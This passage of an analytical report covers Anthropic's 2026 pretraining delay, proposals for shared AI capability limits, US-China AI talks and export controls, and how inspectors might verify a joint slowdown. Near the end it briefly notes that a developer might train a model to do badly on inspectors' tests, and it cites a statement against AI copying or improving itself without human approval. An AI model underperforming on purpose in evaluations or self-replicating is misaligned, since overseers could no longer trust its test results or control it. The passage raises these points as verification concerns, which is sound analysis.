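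Amodei's answer in September was therefore at least six months old. Anthropic had used it more than three months before filing for the share offering, so he hadn't invented it to excuse the company's conduct that autumn. But the dates also count against Anthropic, because it weakened its promise to pause on its own just months before its chief executive decided that models had become dangerous enough to justify slowing down.

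In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gave a reason for Anthropic to call for a slowdown without stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a competitor does, stopping alone would lower the chance to 60%. If a joint slowdown would raise it to 90%, a figure invented here for illustration, Anthropic should ask everyone to slow down but keep building itself until they agree.

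On those assumptions, Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally is little evidence about its sincerity. The weak assumption is that Anthropic is safer than its competitors. Any company can believe that about itself, and the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu used similar reasoning to justify his own work. The argument also applies only to a slowdown long enough to lose the lead, and a company that is a few months ahead can wait a few weeks without losing it.

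### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of this kind. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects including alignment work. Customers could still use all existing models.

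This was probably the most expensive thing Anthropic did for safety that autumn, and it went further than the company had told investors five weeks earlier that it would. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two he wants for safety research.

Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. This suspicion is reasonable, since the scores Anthropic published a few days later show that it had a new and much stronger internal model in November. Moving 100 people is harder to explain that way. A third commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay, and METR's team might notice one too.

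Competitors' problems may also have let Anthropic wait six weeks without losing much ground. RogerDearnaley wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much, and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because distillation had become harder.

Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had already raised its money, so he wasn't trying to impress buyers in the offering with the company's caution. But if he expected the news to worry them, he had a reason to wait until after the sale. Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's record closely, says the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

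### A shared limit

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Companies would raise the limits over time, but could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before later training teaches it to carry out tasks.

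Amodei had said that Anthropic needed coordination to slow down, and its largest American competitor was now offering to coordinate. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing" and published Anthropic's loss figures, a kind of data AI companies usually keep secret. But he didn't think a limit should rest on loss alone.

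Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149). A limit based on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

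These are good technical reasons, but two companies can also argue for a long time about how to measure a limit while their models improve.

凤凰网 also points to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's and New York's AI safety laws use that number as the threshold for frontier models. The disclosure could bring more regulation on Anthropic, so a company trying to avoid regulation would have had good reason to keep it quiet. Anthropic has instead argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would cover more of its own models, but it could also cover developers that are further behind, which the Global Times' experts accuse the leading companies of wanting.

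## How Washington and Beijing responded

AI companies can discuss a shared limit among themselves, but only governments could extend one to China. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that in September both presidents rebuffed the American tech industry's calls to slow AI. They did agree to keep talking about the risks of AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents.

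### Why American officials rejected a slowdown

Trump responded on 13 September, the day after Amodei published. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Associated Press reported. According to a Reuters report that Chen quotes, he also dismissed people who warn about AI as "very negative forces", though he spoke of putting guardrails in place. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said the same day that Congress wouldn't take the lead in regulating AI safety. He also accepted some guardrails but warned that losing the American edge to China would be a "national security threat".

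The administration had flatly rejected calls to slow down, citing the race with China, according to *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a softer line, telling Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks and the "bifurcation of our two systems". The Global Times commentary had made a similar point three days earlier, warning that shutting China out of the global industry would make AI harder to control.

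Trump and Johnson want to beat China, yet they opposed a slowdown because they expected it to let Chinese companies catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a slowdown would hurt China, though the Global Times held that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, was more careful. He told Chen that Americans fear China would catch up faster if their country slowed down, and that containing China was therefore crowding out work on safety. This is a fair criticism of Trump and Johnson, but it doesn't support the claim that Amodei proposed a slowdown to hurt China.

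However, the officials objected only to the limits on American companies. The restrictions on China had much more support in Washington, and the administration tightened them two months later.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply

Asked about the essay on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that everyone should promote its open and inclusive development. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest.

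Guo and the newspaper agreed that confrontation makes AI harder to govern. But the commentary called the plan hypocritical and short-sighted, while Guo, in the published parts of his answer, did not mention Amodei's motives, Anthropic's sales, American hegemony or a Cold War. He had good reason to be careful, because Chinese and American officials were about to discuss AI in New York and Xi was due in Washington the following week.

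It isn't obvious what Guo meant by fearmongering. Curi and Caputo connect his remarks to the American companies' calls to slow down, which would make them partly a complaint about exaggerated warnings of disaster. Chen reads them as criticism of what Amodei wrote about China. Chen's reading fits better with Xi's own remarks later that month about the need to keep AI under human control.

### The New York talks and the Washington summit

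The two governments already had plans to discuss the risks of frontier AI in mid-September, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times on the 14th. They presumably made those plans before the essay appeared. On Sunday 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI only one sentence, after an account of the trade talks.

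Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent used the meetings to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met. The summit's main result on AI was therefore largely ready in advance.

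On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi gave more weight to the risks, saying in his opening remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

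The two governments then announced the channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that neither government said which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other. Neither measure limits what any company can build. The summit produced no major breakthroughs on any subject, according to an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

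The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. But Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the next day, still calls it artificial intelligence. The name could cause problems in later negotiations because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A promise to limit "super intelligence" could therefore cover every AI model or none that exists yet.

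### New export controls on both sides

Both governments extended their export controls over the next two months. On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future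 of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft makes it harder for Beijing to object to export controls on principle, since Beijing too would decide which AI technology foreigners may have. But the draft is much narrower than the American controls and would presumably exempt models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3. It might also help in a future negotiation, because a government that licenses exports of advanced models learns something about what its companies have built, and it would need that knowledge to enforce a limit.

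On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop China from using American chips in other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the department now requires licences for sales of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because it saw a high risk of companies diverting chips to China through those countries. The journalist Derek Johnson writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo.

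Anthropic had been asking for such measures long before the essay, and officials had their own reasons to act, so the essay may not have influenced the rule. Still, Washington adopted more of the restrictions on China without accepting a slowdown for American companies, which resembles what Hu Xijin had warned about.

Chinese officials evidently cared more about the binding rule than about an executive's opinions. Guo was much harsher about the rule than he had been about the essay. He called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

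### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November despite the dispute over chips. They talked for an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a good deal of warmth between them, including a brief hug at the airport. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi called for more coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump named "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation.

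Trump told NBC that both presidents thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could hold the technology back. His support for guardrails may be a smaller change than it seems from September, when he wanted to leave things as they were, because he had also mentioned guardrails the day after Amodei's essay.

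Bessent had described more practical plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a planned "action plan" for the whole relationship but no session of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

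### China's position on governance and slowing down

China set out its official position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It supports keeping AI under human control and making systems that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Amodei's coalition of democracies is close to what the initiative opposes.

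Chinese diplomats also treat unequal access to AI as a governance problem. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. According to Chen, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that China was helping other countries share in AI's benefits and wanted to bridge the divides between them. A slowdown would not help a country that has little AI, and tight control of the most advanced systems could leave that country more dependent on whoever is ahead.

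No senior Chinese official appears to have endorsed slowing down, even though an American slowdown would give Chinese companies a chance to catch up. Amodei wanted to combine the slowdown with tighter restrictions and eventually ask China to accept limits as well. If Beijing had praised the slowdown, it would have found those limits harder to refuse.

Some leading Chinese scientists have supported different limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Western researchers in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Yao also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad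 scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The concern about self-improvement is very close to Amodei's, but neither statement calls for China to stay behind the United States, so signing them does not amount to supporting his plan.

### What inspectors would have to check

Even if both governments wanted a joint limit, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Amodei compares the problem to nuclear arms control, but a forbidden training run is harder to recognise from a satellite than a missile silo, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

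Inspectors could start with the chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. They would need to know roughly how many each country has and where they are. For example, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a company gets 40% of that speed in training. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, would take:

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

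Such a run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, or 290 days on 10,000, so a country would need to hide a large number of chips to do it quickly in secret. That might be possible. Smugglers apparently moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia, which would be 75,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, enough to finish the same run in under six weeks.

Inspectors can't tell from a chip count what a company does with its chips, so they would also have to check the training runs. They could look at records or at electronic monitors inside the data centre. To avoid detection, a company might split a run between several sites or disguise it as ordinary service to customers. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, while a lower one would mean inspecting many more companies and data centres.

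The last thing to check is what the finished models can do, which is easiest with open-weight models. American officials can study Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, but Chinese officials can't do the same with Claude. Unreleased models are harder for both sides to check, because inspectors would have to find out that a model existed, get access to it, and make sure its developer hadn't trained it to do badly on their tests.

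### Why each side distrusts inspection

An inspector who can see enough to verify a limit can probably also learn something useful to a competitor. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish some of its evidence because it might help competitors, so it would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors. The US government also accuses Chinese companies of taking American technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists the White House memo on "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI among the hostile acts and accusations that preceded Trump's visit to Beijing in May. American officials who believe that memo would worry that Chinese inspectors might spy and that Chinese companies might cheat on any agreement.

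China has its own reasons to refuse. An honest list of its chips would show how many were smuggled and how well its own manufacturers are doing. Washington could use that information to write better export controls, as it used its own information about diversion to write the November rule. Disclosure would therefore be risky for China even if it fully intended to comply, at least while the controls remained in place. This is a serious problem for Amodei, who would keep the controls during any talks.

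Huang Jingyang, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects only voluntary cooperation between the United States and China. Verification is difficult and touches on "technological sovereignty" (技术主权), according to a summary of his October interview, *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026). He thinks the two countries may be able to report malicious use and unusual incidents to each other, and let their scientists meet. These steps are easier because neither government has to admit inspectors. But a government could hide an incident by not reporting it, so these steps couldn't enforce a slowdown.

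### Whether the quarrel changed the prospects for cooperation

Cooperation on AI was already limited and relations were strained when Amodei published his essay. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. The accusations Axios lists came from the same spring. The New York talks went ahead four months later, eight days after the essay, and the governments agreed on the incident channel that American officials had been preparing. There is no sign that the newspaper's attack or the essay delayed the talks or the agreement.

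Analysts mostly attribute the modest results to the rivalry between the two countries. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value each places on AI for global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful, telling the Associated Press that working-level talks and crisis-management mechanisms could make the relationship more durable. The American chip rule has since tested that relationship more seriously than the essay did. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the rule as one of several threats to the détente.

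A joint slowdown was unlikely before September, and the quarrel may have made it slightly less likely by giving Chinese readers a reason to associate slowing down with containment. The study of adversarial language that Falcucci mentions supports this, though it concerned public opinion. But the essay also helped turn a proposal from AI researchers into one that two presidents had to answer, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were among those who briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks the day before the summit. Both presidents still rejected the proposal, more because of competition than because of anything Amodei or the Global Times wrote.

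Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would do more to make a later limit possible than anything else the governments have discussed. The two countries can't agree on a limit on what models can do until they agree on how to measure it, and they can compare tests without revealing their chips or unreleased models.
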